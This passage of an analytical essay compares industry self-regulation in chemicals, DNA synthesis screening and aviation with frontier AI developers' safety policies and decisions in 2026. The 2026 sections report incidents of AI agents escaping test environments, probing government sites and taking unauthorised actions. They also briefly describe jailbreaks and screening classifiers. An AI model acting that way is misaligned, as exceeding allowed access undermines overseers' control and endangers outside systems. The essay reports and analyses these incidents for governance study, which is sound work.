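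The code listed more than 100 management practices, covering areas such as pollution, worker safety and emergency planning. It specified the kinds of work members had to do, but not the results they had to achieve. A member had to keep reducing waste, for instance, but could have done so by using less paper in its offices. Each company assessed its own progress and reported it to the association. The association could expel members, but when *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) tested whether the code worked, no member had ever been expelled for failing to follow it.

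King and Lenox used emissions that American factories reported to the government from 1987 to 1996. Their sample contained 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 firms, of which 130 were members in 1990 and 160 in 1996. Members were larger than average and owned about a third of the facilities. King and Lenox weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, then compared each facility's emissions with the level expected for its size and branch of the industry.

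Firms that polluted more than expected were more likely to be members. This could mean that they wanted help, or that they wanted protection from criticism. After 1990, members improved more slowly than non-members. The difference was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox controlled for each firm's permanent characteristics, but this stricter test relied only on firms that joined or left during the period, and most members had belonged from the start. They concluded that the code had probably not made members improve faster, and were more cautious about saying that it had slowed them down.

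The industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by almost half over the period. After 1990, non-members improved faster than before, while members' pace did not change. Much of the industry-wide improvement may be due to a law Congress passed in 1986, also in response to Bhopal, that made factories publish their emissions. Neighbours and journalists could then single out a polluter whether or not it had signed the code.

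One reason for caution is that members may have reported their emissions more honestly than other firms did, which would make them look dirtier at the outset. The study also did not measure accidents or worker safety, where the code may have had more effect. The oil spill commission judged Responsible Care more favorably and credited informal pressure from leading firms, but for pollution the emissions data are better evidence than executives' accounts of their meetings.

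Incentives seem to explain why the code exists. Jennifer Nash, who studied the environmental codes of American trade associations, observes that they emerged only in industries that the public distrusted or considered unsafe. Chemical companies faced so much hostility that they would probably have adopted some code in most reruns of history, even if a different plant had leaked. But the same incentives did not require the code to be effective, because a company gained from the industry's better reputation whether or not it cut its own pollution.

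King and Lenox compare this with INPO, which had fewer firms to watch, members that hardly competed with each other, and a regulator that could step in. American antitrust law also limits how severely companies may punish one another for breaking a shared code. King and Lenox suggest that self-regulation needs penalties from well-informed outsiders.

### DNA synthesis: two standards in one month

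Companies that make DNA to order, like frontier AI developers, face the risk that a customer could use their product to build a biological weapon. About 50 firms were selling gene-length DNA by 2009. One of them, Blue Heron Biotechnology, had begun checking its orders after the anthrax letters of 2001. Its software compared each order with the genetic sequences of known pathogens, and an expert examined any close match and the customer who placed the order. Many other suppliers adopted similar checks over the next few years, though some refused.

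In 2006 a reporter for *The Guardian* had a short piece of smallpox DNA delivered to a house in London. Epstein, Williams and Sharkey (2026), in *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies*, think suppliers probably took the story as a warning that one misused order could cause trouble for all of them. The suppliers also wanted to influence any regulation before governments wrote it.

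In 2008, five German firms, under the name International Association Synthetic Biology, were the first to draft a common code. It required firms to screen every order automatically and have a human expert judge the closest match. In the summer of 2009, two of the largest suppliers, GENEART and DNA2.0, proposed a cheaper method, in which a computer would check orders against a regularly updated list of dangerous sequences, with no expert involved.

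The cheaper method's cost advantage mattered more as gene prices fell. In an invented example, if one order in 20 needs a $40 review, reviews add an average of $2 per order. That is 0.2% of the price of a $1,000 gene but 4% of the price of a $50 gene. Stephen Maurer, a lawyer who had helped write the German firms' code and so was not neutral, warned in a news story reposted by the Lifeboat Foundation that the contest had become "a race to the bottom".

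The race did not happen. Issues in Science and Technology's *Double-Edged DNA* recounts that the proposal met strong resistance because it would catch less than existing methods, and that its supporters had backed off by September. The German association finished its code on 3 November. Sixteen days later, GENEART, DNA2.0, Blue Heron and two other suppliers announced a rival body, the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, with its own protocol. The two standards were nearly identical in substance, and both kept the human expert.

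The stricter method probably prevailed because many suppliers already used it. Scientists, journalists and large pharmaceutical customers would have seen that a firm dropping its experts in 2009 was lowering its standards. If the two big firms had proposed their list in 2002, when hardly anyone screened orders, it would have looked like progress. Blue Heron's early decision may therefore have mattered a good deal, although other suppliers had their own reasons to begin screening after the anthrax attacks.

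Moving first helped the method more than it helped the German association. Several large firms refused to sign the association's code because an expert committee independent of them would have settled the technical details. The new consortium's five members had about 80% of the world's capacity, according to its founding announcement, so they could set a standard without anyone else's agreement, and smaller firms had no say in it.

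The norm then lasted without a law requiring it. The US government's 2010 guidance was less strict than the companies' own protocols, as *Negotiating the dynamics of uncomfortable knowledge* points out, but the consortium kept a stricter standard. In 2024, *Developing a Common Global Baseline for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* reported that no country legally required screening. The consortium now has 36 members and still covers about 80% of the market, according to *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids* (2026). The remaining fifth is a serious weakness, because a customer refused by one supplier can try another.

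### Boeing's answer to the A320neo

Boeing and Airbus make nearly all the world's large passenger jets. In December 2010 Airbus announced the A320neo, a version of its main short-haul aircraft with more efficient engines. Boeing had been considering an entirely new aircraft to replace its 737. In July 2011 American Airlines, a loyal Boeing customer, ordered 260 Airbus jets and agreed to buy 100 re-engined 737s that Boeing had not yet formally decided to build. Boeing launched the re-engined aircraft, the 737 MAX, a month later.

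Modifying the 737 was faster and cheaper than designing a new aircraft. Regulators could certify the modified plane as a variant of the existing 737, and airlines would not have to retrain their pilots in simulators. Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if simulator training was necessary. Most companies in Boeing's position would probably have made the same choice.

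That choice was awkward because Boeing had designed the 737 in the 1960s to sit close to the ground, so that small airports could load it without special equipment. This left little room for large modern engines under the wings, so engineers mounted them further forward and higher, which changed how the aircraft handled when its nose pointed steeply upward. Boeing added software called MCAS to push the nose down in such cases.

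*The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues, 2026) describes how MCAS, a flight-control system on Boeing's 737 MAX, grew from a minor system for rare situations into a powerful one that relied on a single sensor. Boeing judged each change acceptable at the time. In October 2018 and March 2019, faulty sensor readings caused MCAS to force a plane's nose down repeatedly, and the two crashes killed 346 people.

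The US regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), had delegated much of the safety analysis to Boeing employees. A congressional investigation found that FAA managers had overruled objections from the agency's own engineers. After the crashes, the FAA stopped letting Boeing issue the final safety certificates for new 737 MAX aircraft. In September 2025, it let the company resume issuing some of them.

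Competition explains why Boeing modified the 737, but it did not require the company to design a system, MCAS, that one faulty sensor could activate. The aircraft already carried two of these sensors, and a related system on a Boeing military tanker compared readings from both of its own. Chance also affected when the first fatal crash happened. MCAS had misfired on the same aircraft the day before, and an off-duty pilot who happened to be in the cockpit helped the crew regain control.

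### How rule-breaking becomes normal

The sociologist Diane Vaughan coined the phrase *normalization of deviance* in her study of the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke apart in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Engineers had known for years that hot gas was eroding the rubber seals in the shuttle's booster rockets, although the design did not allow for any erosion. But every flight returned safely, and managers gradually came to treat erosion as an acceptable risk. On the night before the launch, engineers warned that cold weather could make the seals fail. The normal rule was to prove that a launch was safe, but managers in effect asked the engineers to prove that this one was unsafe.

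Barkett and colleagues draw four mechanisms from Vaughan and later writers. *Production pressure* makes safety checks look like obstacles. *False assurance* leads people to treat the absence of a disaster as proof of safety. *Structural secrecy* keeps warnings from the people who could act on them, simply because large organisations divide work among departments. *Erosion of independent oversight* occurs when regulators and companies grow used to cooperating.

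It is easy to underestimate how much false assurance a run of successes can give. The space shuttle *Challenger* was destroyed on the shuttle programme's 25th flight. If the risk of disaster had been 1 in 25 per flight, there would still have been a 38% chance that the first 24 flights all succeeded. At a risk of 1 in 100, the chance would have been 79%. The 24 successes were therefore only about twice as likely at the lower risk as at the higher one, which makes them weak evidence for relaxing a rule.

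Vaughan found that the managers and engineers who approved the launch sincerely believed it was safe. Heavier penalties do little to deter people who see no danger. Vaughan's account differs from the incentives view, which holds that managers who break a safety rule have weighed the gain against the risk. The two accounts overlap, however, because production pressure is itself an incentive.

Normalization can also make similar firms diverge by chance. Suppose two companies would each relax a safeguard after three releases without a public scare. Each release has a 20% chance of causing a scare, which would make that company keep the safeguard permanently. Each company then has a 51% chance (0.8³) of relaxing its safeguard. The chance that exactly one of them does so is about 50%, even though their rules and incentives are identical.

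Barkett and colleagues argue that all four mechanisms operate at frontier AI developers. Companies treat good test results and uneventful releases as evidence of safety, and they write, apply and enforce their own safety frameworks, much as Boeing's staff certified Boeing's aircraft. The researchers admit that the evidence is also consistent with companies revising their frameworks because they are learning. In their proposed test, revisions that follow new safety findings would point to learning, while revisions that follow competitors' moves and loosen the rules would point to normalization.

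Under this test, the clauses that let Anthropic and OpenAI lower their safeguards if a competitor acts recklessly look like normalization. But each company has revised its framework only a few times, and revisions often follow both a safety finding and a rival's release, so the test will rarely be conclusive for now.

### The cases side by side

| Case | Firms | Trigger | Enforcement | Persistence | Part played by chance |
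|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light-water reactors | Two main American builders at first | The Navy's need for a submarine engine | None, but switching was expensive | Since the 1950s | Possibly large: the first customer was a navy |
| Nuclear inspections | 26 operators in 2011 | Three Mile Island, 1979 | Regulator, insurer and fellow executives | Since 1979 | Large for the date, moderate for the methods |
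| Responsible Care | 130 to 160 members among about 1,500 firms | Bhopal, 1984 | Mild peer pressure in the 1990s | Since 1989 in the United States | Small for having a code |
| DNA screening | Five with about 80% of the market | Fear of misuse, without a disaster | Reputation and customers | Since 2009 | Moderate: an early supplier set expectations |
| 737 MAX | Two | The A320neo, 2010 | The FAA, partly through Boeing's own staff | Delegation reduced after 2019, partly restored in 2025 | Small for modifying the 737, large for the fatal flaw |

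Having few firms did not guarantee good practice. Boeing had only one competitor, Airbus, and still produced the 737 MAX, while 26 nuclear operators built the strictest system of mutual inspection in the table. Those operators sold electricity in separate regions and lost little by helping each other, whereas Boeing could lose an order for hundreds of aircraft to Airbus in a week. Frontier developers are closer to Boeing in their exposure to competition.

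Chance seems to have had less influence on whether an industry adopted some common practice than on what the practice contained. If AI is similar, *p* would be high for "developers publish some safety policy" and much lower for any particular rule in that policy.

### Why the comparison may mislead

Famous disasters are over-represented among these cases. Barkett and colleagues chose theirs because investigators had documented them thoroughly, and they say that such cases cannot be used to estimate how often drift ends in failure. Many firms may have relaxed a rule, suffered no harm and been right to relax it, but those decisions do not lead to public inquiries. With so few cases, it is also hard to tell a cause from a coincidence.

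Knowing the outcome also affects how people judge a safety arrangement. In January 2011 the oil spill commission praised the FAA's reliance on engineers employed by Boeing and other manufacturers as a good example of government and industry sharing experts. The praise was reasonable, because far more people were flying than in the 1950s and far fewer aircraft were crashing. By 2019 the same arrangement looked like a cause of two fatal crashes.

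The older industries also changed more slowly. Boeing had five decades of experience with the 737, and INPO inspectors can apply what they learn at one reactor to the next. Even the oil industry doubted that it could fully copy INPO, because its sites and equipment vary widely and companies fear revealing their technology to competitors. A frontier developer may replace its best model within months, so what inspectors learned about it would soon be out of date.

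These other industries also had older regulators. The FAA dates from 1958, and the United States has regulated nuclear power since the 1950s. INPO could be discreet with its members partly because it was backed by a regulator that could close plants. On the other hand, frontier developers employ many people to work on catastrophic risks, and they discuss the danger more openly than NASA or Boeing did. Barkett and colleagues concede this advantage but doubt that awareness is enough while developers remain under pressure to release models.

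Of the four industries, DNA synthesis most resembles frontier AI. It was young in 2009, a few firms dominated it, no specialised regulator supervised it, and the main danger was misuse by customers. But a DNA supplier that reviews an order carefully loses only a little money, while a frontier developer that delays a model may lose its lead. The DNA case is therefore a better guide to practices such as testing and reporting than to pauses.

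## Three decisions of 2026 as tests

Unlike the DNA suppliers, frontier developers had to choose between a precaution and their place in the market at least three times in 2026. In the last week of February, Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause and refused the Pentagon's terms for using its models. In September, OpenAI stopped training its most capable models for about four weeks.

If incentives determine safety practices, developers should change a practice when the incentives for it change, and rivals under similar pressure should act alike. If either prediction fails, the explanation has to come from chance, early choices or imitation.

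### Anthropic withdraws its promise to pause

Anthropic's old policy required it to pause if its safeguards fell behind its models, but the policy had an escape clause. In 2023 the clause covered only an extreme emergency, such as a clearly malicious developer about to cause a global catastrophe. From October 2024 Anthropic could invoke it if a competitor was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards, although Anthropic would then also have pressed the US government to regulate. As GovAI notes, the clause made all the commitments conditional in principle.

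Version 3.0, which Anthropic released on 24 February 2026, splits the old commitments into two groups. Anthropic will keep its existing protections against chemical and biological misuse whatever its competitors do. More demanding safeguards, such as security strong enough to stop a foreign state from stealing a model's weights, are now recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic will adopt them only if other companies do, or if it has a clear lead.

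Anthropic also replaced a threshold that it might have reached fairly soon. Under the old policy, once a model could do all the work of an entry-level researcher at the company, Anthropic would have had to make a formal argument that it had reduced the risks to an acceptable level. The new threshold is a model that can compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one, and even then the formal argument is only recommended.

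In return, Anthropic promised to disclose more. It will publish a Risk Report every three to six months, and the reports will cover unreleased models if they pose significant extra risks. If Anthropic goes ahead with a model partly because it adds little to the danger from other companies' models, its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the report. Anthropic also keeps a public list of safety goals, the Frontier Safety Roadmap, which it describes as ambitious but not binding.

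Under both the old escape clause and the new policy, Anthropic takes the strictest precautions only if its rivals do, but the two start from different defaults. Suppose five companies all followed the old rule and began with strict safeguards. None would see a rival fall short, so none would have a reason to relax. If all five instead followed the new rule and began with looser safeguards, none would see a rival do better, and the safeguards would stay loose until one company gained a clear lead. Both outcomes are stable, so the default determines which one the companies end up with.

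Anthropic has made one new promise that works against this. If it has strong evidence that a competitor's safeguards are more effective, it will make a significant effort to match them, provided it can do so at a similar cost. In the Moran example with five companies, a practice that neither helps nor harms its users spreads to all five 20% of the time if it starts at one company and 40% of the time if it starts at two. A reliable promise by one company to match the others could therefore double the chance that a cheap safeguard spreads. The promise does little to spread a safeguard as expensive as a pause, because a competitor would have to pause first and Anthropic could still object to the cost.

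Holden Karnofsky led the rewrite and had pushed for it for about a year. He attributes it mainly to flaws in the design it replaced, and denies that a sudden rise in danger or new pessimism about regulation prompted it. Under the original design, the next levels would have required protection against state-backed thieves, and Anthropic's leaders thought their models might well reach those levels within two years. Karnofsky saw no way to build such protection in time without pausing development, potentially for years, or doing something with much the same effect. That prospect also gave the company a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold.

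Karnofsky also did not expect a pause by one company to persuade anyone else. In May 2025 Anthropic switched on its level 3 protections because it could no longer make a good case that the risk of helping novices build weapons was low. Nine months later, after much more work, including a randomised trial, it still lacked compelling evidence that the risk was high. Karnofsky expects this uncertainty to last a long time, and thinks a company that stopped work during it would probably seem to be raising a false alarm.

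Anthropic's official justification was slightly different. It described a collective action problem, in which a developer that slows down alone falls behind less careful ones. Karnofsky agrees that this would happen but doubts that many competitors want to slow down. A conditional promise is an opening offer that others might accept if the company is right, but if Karnofsky is right, the condition will probably never be met without a law.

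### Did the old policy change anything?

Karnofsky says Anthropic's researchers prioritized work on resisting *jailbreaks*, prompts that trick a model into ignoring its safeguards, largely because the written policy created pressure to succeed. For this work, Anthropic built classifiers, separate programs that screen a model's inputs and outputs. His account is evidence against a strict incentives view, on which the policy should have made no difference because Anthropic would have taken the profitable precautions anyway.

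The harder part was getting many departments to cooperate. Engineers had to fit the classifiers into the company's products and keep them fast and cheap. Other staff dealt with customers whose harmless requests the classifiers had blocked, and with partners who sold Anthropic's models on their own platforms. Most of these people had other priorities, and many had their own opinions about what was dangerous. The policy gave them a common goal and put one officer in charge of it. Karnofsky believes Anthropic would not have reached the same level of resistance without something very much like the policy.

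This testimony deserves some weight because it favours the rules he was replacing. But several other developers added safeguards against biological misuse in 2025, so Anthropic might have built a weaker version anyway. Karnofsky is also unsure whether the result justified the effort. He thinks the policy had mixed effects on security, and that its focus on protecting model weights may have drawn attention away from many small, dull improvements.

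GovAI's researchers disliked the new policy at first but came to see it more favourably. They had already doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and they prefer an honest statement of limits to a promise the company would break. They welcome the Risk Reports, particularly for unreleased models. But they also think the change makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. Breaking a promise to pause would have attracted scrutiny from the public and perhaps from regulators, whereas admitting to high risk in a report and proceeding anyway would attract less. They add that Anthropic still sets its own goals and judges its own progress, and that by its own reasoning it should be campaigning harder for regulation.

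Other critics had treated the commitment as binding and felt misled. Anthropic could point to its escape clause, but it had described the policy as a public commitment and had not corrected people who took it literally. Karnofsky accepts that the company is responsible for that impression. Some critics still say the original promise was stronger than Anthropic now suggests. Their complaint also matters for the new policy, because its promise to match competitors relies on the same kind of trust.

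Anthropic's choices fit the incentives view closely, because it kept the protections it had already paid for and withdrew the promises that were about to become expensive. A defender could reply that the company's leaders had learned that the rules were badly designed. The two explanations are hard to separate because Karnofsky openly aims for the most risk reduction per unit of harm to the business, so the harm a rule does to the business is part of what he means by bad design.

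Karnofsky's role gives only modest support to the view that particular people make the difference. He joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025 to work mainly on the policy, and without him the rewrite might have come later or looked different. But he had also helped METR develop the idea of such policies in 2023. When someone who helped create a practice later leads its revision, new circumstances are a more likely explanation than new personnel. He says a voluntary pause was never one of his main goals.

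### What OpenAI paused, and when

OpenAI stopped work twice in 2026, and press accounts differ about the dates. *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (Kahn, 2026) dates the first pause to late July, while *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (Axios, 2026) described it on 19 August as still under way. Both accounts are partly right, because *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026), published on 18 August, described a two-week pause that had already ended and other restrictions that continued.

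| Date | What OpenAI stopped or resumed |
|---|---|
| Late July | After the attack on Hugging Face, it stopped running frontier models in its research clusters on tasks that could execute code or reach the internet, then restored some of this work under new controls |
| Between late July and 18 August | For two weeks, it stopped reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release |
| 18 August | Its largest planned run of reinforcement learning remained on hold, as did many tasks involving Astra, while smaller training runs continued |
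| 25 September | It announced that it had stopped training and evaluating its most capable models and running them with tools |
| 23 October | It said it had resumed training its most advanced models |

Another escape from a test environment, on 20 September, prompted the second pause. The Beijing newspaper 北京商报 reported in *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026) that the pause applied only to internal research, so ChatGPT users noticed nothing. According to Condon's *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (2026), OpenAI said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" and that it expected to pause again. OpenAI tightened security and barred internet access before resuming, Reuters reported in *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). No outside body had to approve the new safeguards.

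### Why a pause can pay

A company that cares only about profit may still pause training after an accident and resume it later, without anyone's values having to change. Suppose each week of pausing costs $100 million and another public escape would cost $3 billion in lost customers, lawsuits and stricter laws (these figures are invented). If a week of training carries a 5% chance of an escape, the expected loss is $150 million, so the company should pause. Once better barriers reduce the chance to 1%, the expected loss falls to $30 million, so the company should resume.

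OpenAI had more specific reasons to stop. Andrew Freedman, who cofounded the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios that without a pause even more of its researchers would have left. The company was also expected to go public, and investors dislike surprises of this kind. Chips were also scarce. In the second week of September, OpenAI halted new sign-ups for its $200 subscription to keep enough computing power for existing customers, as Siddiqui (2026) reported in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*. Pausing research could free chips for paying customers, though there is no evidence that OpenAI used its pause this way.

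Some internet users were more suspicious. *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周* (刘, 2026), a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, describes their worry that companies might learn to cite safety when a training run has merely gone badly. An outsider would find it hard to tell the difference. However, OpenAI estimated that its new monitoring system uses about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors, and it admitted that the precautions had caused long delays in its research.

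OpenAI was under strong commercial pressure to avoid delays. Its revenue had grown by only 18% from the first quarter to the second, to $6.7 billion, while Anthropic's second-quarter revenue was more than $11.5 billion. In a simple race model, a company that is behind takes more risks. OpenAI was behind in sales but perhaps not in technology, so its pause is only weak evidence against such models.

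Anthropic's conduct over the same months is a better test. Its models had also got into outside computer systems during evaluations. The company found three cases among more than 141,000 test runs and attributed them to misconfigured networks. On 14 August it said that its most capable models would not require a pause if it followed the safeguards in its latest report. But according to 北京商报, it later moved about 150 product engineers to security and reliability work, froze some of its reinforcement learning environments and paused non-essential training. Cotra (2026) notes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that by late September both companies had reported slowing reinforcement learning to improve safety.

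The two rivals therefore moved in the same direction, and the one with the more serious incidents stopped more of its work. The incentives view predicts this. The companies' reputations would not have predicted it, since Anthropic had the better safety grade but OpenAI took the more drastic step. There is also little sign of imitation. Both companies were reacting to their own incidents, and they had a common cause to act because Britain's AI Security Institute had reported unauthorised actions by both companies' models in early August.

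Chance had some influence on which company suffered the worst incident and in which month, but less on whether one would happen. OpenAI later acknowledged dozens of other cases in which its agents had acted without permission, so a serious public incident was likely before long.

An early choice may explain part of what OpenAI did in August. Since 2023, its Preparedness Framework had called for safeguards during the development of any Critical model. On 7 August, the company concluded that Astra might be one, and it then extended its monitoring to every use of Astra with tools. But the framework cannot explain the first restrictions, which OpenAI imposed before it reached this conclusion.

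The recent departures of Johannes Heidecke and other senior safety staff fit this account least well. If a practice depends on its advocates, OpenAI should have become less careful after they left, at least for a while. Instead it paused, though the departures may have caused the pause by alarming the executives, as Freedman's remark suggests.

### The call for shared limits

On 30 November Altman and Brockman asked every frontier developer to accept limits on how capable AI may become relative to people. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, they gave human control as the reason both to keep building AI and to limit it. According to Constantin's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026), the limits could loosen as safety methods improve, and a developer would have to show that it has enough safeguards before passing each one. The first limit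 would depend on whether people can still monitor what the models do. Altman and Brockman did not propose a level for it, or say who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that cheated.

They did propose a measure, *perplexity*, which shows how well a model, before its later training, predicts the next fragment of text. A model with a perplexity of 3 is as uncertain as if choosing among three equally likely fragments. Developers usually report the logarithm of this number, the *loss*. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99, and OpenAI's models began to solve open problems in mathematics at a loss of about 0.76. If the logarithm is natural, these losses correspond to perplexities of about 2.7 and 2.1. The figures come from The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026).

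Jared Kaplan, a cofounder of Anthropic, replied on 4 December that companies cannot compare their scores, because each uses its own private code to measure them. He also warned that a cap on this measure would push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which might be more dangerous. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1, for example, have almost the same loss, about 0.904, but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's capability index, because o1 gained its advantage in later training. Kaplan suggested placing outside evaluators inside the companies.

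Each company was thus recommending something it already had. OpenAI has tracked this score since at least 2019, and Anthropic had promised in September to admit evaluators. Familiar tools are easier to adopt, so habit and self-interest would both lead to these choices. OpenAI's *Pacing our model development* records that the company had also asked California to require monitoring during training and evaluation. It did so shortly after it began to pay for such monitoring itself, and the law would make its competitors bear the same cost.

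The proposal may still be sincere, since a company that wanted to be careful but would fall behind if it acted alone would ask for the same rule. Altman and Brockman wrote that the September pause had come "at a real competitive cost", and argued for shared rules so that cautious developers would not fall behind. Anthropic had given much the same reason in February for dropping its promise. Despite their different histories and leaders, both companies had come to take some precautions alone and make the most burdensome ones depend on what their rivals do. Similar pressure seems the simplest explanation, although by then each company had also had months to read the other's arguments.

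### The Pentagon's terms

In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. The following January, War Secretary Pete Hegseth decided that such contracts should allow any lawful use of the models. Anthropic wanted to keep two exceptions, for mass surveillance of Americans and for weapons that choose and attack targets without human involvement. On 24 February, the day Anthropic released its new safety policy, Hegseth met Amodei and gave him until the 27th to drop the exceptions.

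Amodei publicly refused on the 26th. On the 27th, about an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models. After the deadline, Hegseth announced he would label the company a supply chain risk, a label that discourages military contractors from using its products. Anthropic challenged the label in two courts, with mixed results.

OpenAI announced its own agreement within hours of the deadline. The agreement allows all lawful uses, but Altman said it also reflected limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons much like Anthropic's. OpenAI would rely on existing law, its own safety software and staff with security clearance to uphold these limits. Within days, after an outcry, OpenAI added stricter wording on surveillance, and Altman conceded that he had rushed the deal. Google made an agreement in April. According to press reports, it states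 that the models are not meant for these two uses but gives Google no right to veto a lawful operation. xAI had already accepted the Pentagon's terms.

Three of the four companies that faced the same demand accepted it. Incentives easily explain their acceptance, since the government is a large customer and had shown what it could do to a company that refused. Of the three decisions in this section, Anthropic's refusal is the hardest to explain by incentives. Anthropic had the same kind of contract as the others and arguably more to lose, because the military already used Claude on classified networks. The company estimated in court that the government's measures could reduce its 2026 revenue by billions of dollars.

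Even so, the refusal may have benefited Anthropic. Within days, Claude became the most downloaded free app in Apple's US App Store. Giving way might have driven out long-serving staff, as changes of model did at the young firms in the Stanford study. Hundreds of employees at Google and OpenAI signed a letter supporting Anthropic's two limits, so the refusal may also have helped it recruit from its rivals. By the end of July, its annualised revenue had passed $65 billion, according to 刘. A $200 million contract is about 0.3% of that, though nobody knows how much Anthropic would have earned if it had accepted.

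There may also have been room for only one company to refuse, as there was for only one open firm in the example of Alder and Birch. The first company to refuse wins most of the admiration and later ones win less, while each refusal makes the Pentagon keener to please the remaining suppliers. Incentives would then explain why only one company refused, but not why it was Anthropic.

The most obvious possible explanation is the company's founders. They had written restrictions on use into their terms before the dispute, and a chief executive with other convictions could have accepted wording like OpenAI's and presented it as a victory. But early choices alone are not enough to keep a company to its restrictions. Google had once promised not to build AI for weapons and had dropped the promise a year earlier.

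Imitation may partly explain OpenAI's agreement. Altman publicly endorsed the same two limits that Anthropic was defending, and OpenAI claimed to have secured them. Anthropic had insisted on exceptions that would apply even if the law allowed the use, whereas OpenAI's limits depended largely on existing law. DiMaggio and Powell would expect a later adopter's limits to be weaker in substance.

The most informative comparison is between Anthropic's two decisions, because the same people made both within three days. They withdrew one promise and stood by another under a direct threat. The Pentagon's deadline can hardly have prompted the new safety policy, which Karnofsky had been working towards for about a year. One might have expected a company acting only on its convictions to keep both promises, and one acting only for revenue to give up both. Anthropic gave up the promise that might have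 made it fall behind the frontier and kept the one that put part of its revenue at risk. Perhaps its leaders will accept losses for their principles up to a limit. They may also have thought that pausing alone would do no good, whereas they could keep their own model out of uses they objected to.

### Scoring the accounts

In the table, an account scores 2 if someone who believed it in January 2026 would have expected the decision, 1 if it explains an important part of the decision, and 0 if it adds little or suggests the opposite decision. The last row gives the strongest alternative to the highest-scoring account.

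| Account | Anthropic drops its pause commitment | OpenAI pauses training | Anthropic refuses the Pentagon's terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incentives | 2: the promise was about to become expensive | 2: both rivals slowed down after incidents | 1: explains the three that accepted |
| Chance in small groups | 0: the change was a year in preparation | 1: affected which company had the worst incident | 0: the refusal was deliberate |
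| Early choices | 1: the framework survived, the pause did not | 1: the 2023 framework covered development | 1: Anthropic was defending existing terms |
| Imitation | 1: rivals had not matched the promise | 0: a common cause is more likely | 0: Anthropic stood alone |
| Particular people | 1: Karnofsky led the change | 0: safety leaders had just left | 2: Amodei refused what others accepted |
| Strongest competing reading | Its leaders learned that the design was bad | OpenAI's leaders were alarmed and accepted the cost | Refusing protected recruitment and the brand |

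Adding up the rows would be misleading, because Anthropic made two of the three decisions and all three are famous for being dramatic. Choosing dramatic decisions probably also lowers the score for chance, since executives deliberate for months over a pause or a confrontation with the government. Chance can have more influence on small, unreported choices, such as the interval between two rounds of tests.

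Some of the scores are also open to dispute. The 1 for imitation in the first column is for copying that did not happen. Anthropic had hoped other companies would adopt equally strict promises, and withdrew its own when too few did. Someone who counts only successful copying would score this 0.

The scores for the Pentagon dispute depend on what Anthropic's leaders expected on 26 February. If they expected customers and recruits to reward a refusal, incentives should score 2 and Amodei's convictions 1. But Hegseth had threatened measures that no American company had faced before, and downloads rose only after the refusal. A leader who refuses without knowing whether the company will gain or lose is acting at least partly on conviction, even if the decision later proves profitable.

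## How to tell chance from incentives when history ran once

The scores for the decisions of 2026 rest on judgement because nobody can give a reliable percentage. The share *p* describes many reruns of history, and we have seen only one run.

Suppose a person starts by treating every value of *p*, the probability that safety frameworks would appear, as equally plausible. History then runs once and frameworks appear. This outcome is more likely when *p* is high, so the person's best estimate of *p* rises from 50% to 67%. But the range that contains *p* with 90% probability still runs from 22% to 97%, so frameworks could have been either unlikely or almost certain to appear.

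Counting companies instead of histories helps less than it seems. If three of five developers have a practice and each decided independently, the same method gives a 57% chance that a developer adopts it, with a range from 27% to 85%. But the real developers did not decide independently, and if all five took a practice from one source, they count as one observation.

Sometimes responsibility for a practice can't be split by percentage between chance and incentives. Suppose a company publishes its test results only if its founder wants to and its customers reward it for doing so. Removing either condition would end the practice, so each accounts for 100% of it, and the two shares add up to 200%.

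### Five firms, two explanations

Researchers often separate causes by *regression*, which finds the weights that best predict an outcome from several measured factors. Here are five invented firms, with customer pressure and the founder's concern about safety each scored from 1 to 5:

| Firm | Customer pressure | Founder's concern | Precautions taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| B | 4 | 4 | 8 |
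| C | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| D | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| E | 1 | 1 | 2 |

Doubling the score for customer pressure predicts the number of precautions perfectly, as does doubling the score for the founder's concern or adding the two scores together. Any two weights that sum to 2 fit equally well, even 5 for customer pressure and −3 for the founder's concern. Measuring the same factors more accurately would not separate their effects, because they rise and fall together.

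Now suppose the founder of D scores 1 and the founder of E scores 2. The two factors no longer match exactly (their correlation is 0.9), so the regression can estimate their effects separately. If D takes four precautions and E takes two, the regression attributes the whole effect to customers. If D takes two and E takes four, it attributes the whole effect to founders. The other three firms fit both explanations, so the result depends entirely on which of D and E takes two more precautions than the other, and one manager's preferences could account for that difference.

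Five firms are too few to test all five accounts this way. A regression with one weight per account and a baseline has six unknowns, so it could fit almost any data from five firms perfectly.

The same difficulty arises with real scores. In *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Anthropic scores 49% on governance and OpenAI 35%, while Microsoft and Amazon, which have far older corporate controls, score 25% and 21%. The paper offers three possible explanations, and four scores are too few to distinguish between them. Frontier AI may need different practices from ordinary corporate governance, the older companies may not have bothered to translate their experience into a framework, or they may face different incentives or have less capacity to write a detailed one.

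### An experiment that did rerun history

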